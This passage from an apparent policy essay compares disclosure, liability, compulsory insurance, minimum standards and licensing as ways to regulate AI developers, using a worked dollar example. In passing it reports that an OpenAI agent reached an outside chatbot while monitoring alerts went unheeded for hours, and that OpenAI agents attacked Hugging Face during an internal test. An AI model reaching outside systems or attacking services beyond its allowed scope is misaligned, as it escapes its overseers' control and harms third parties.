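Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that policymakers should decide which problems need real regulation and then work out what would help. For AI, the right rule depends on why disclosure has failed.

Liability can make a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Suppose the company in the $30 billion example has $5 billion in assets, and courts would make it pay for all the harm it causes until the money ran out. An incident would then cost it all $5 billion, so the safeguard would save it 2% of that, or $100 million a year. Compulsory insurance could cover some of what the company can't pay. If the company had to insure the first $20 billion of harm to others, and the premium equalled the expected claims, the safeguard would also cut its premium by $400 million.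 The table includes the $8 million a year from customers.

| Rules in force | Yearly value of the safeguard to the company |
|---|---|
| Disclosure only | $18 million |
| Disclosure and liability | $108 million |
| Disclosure, liability and compulsory insurance | $508 million |

The last figure is close to the $610 million that the safeguard is worth to everyone. It again depends on the insurer being able to see the safeguard, and if the insurer can't, the value falls back to $108 million. Rare disasters are also hard to price without past claims, and an insurer might refuse to offer $20 billion of cover. Even with liability, victims must still prove that a particular model caused their losses.

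Minimum standards don't depend on an audience or on proof after a disaster. Under disclosure alone, the company in the example gains just $2 million a year by omitting the safeguard, so a rule requiring it would work if the expected penalty exceeded $2 million a year. Standards suit precautions that a regulator can describe and check. When OpenAI's agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but according to Mint the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. A standard could limit that delay. Regulators would still need incident reports to learn which delays and failures matter, because a standard can cover only problems somebody has thought of.

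Licensing is the most direct response to a company that discloses a danger and accepts it, because someone else decides whether the company may go ahead. It would also weaken the argument about competitors, since a licensing body could hold every developer in its jurisdiction to the same requirements. Anthropic itself concludes that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The company wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

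A licensing body could delay useful products, misjudge the evidence or come to favour the large companies it deals with most. It would also need authority over models before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence that covered only public release would have come too late.
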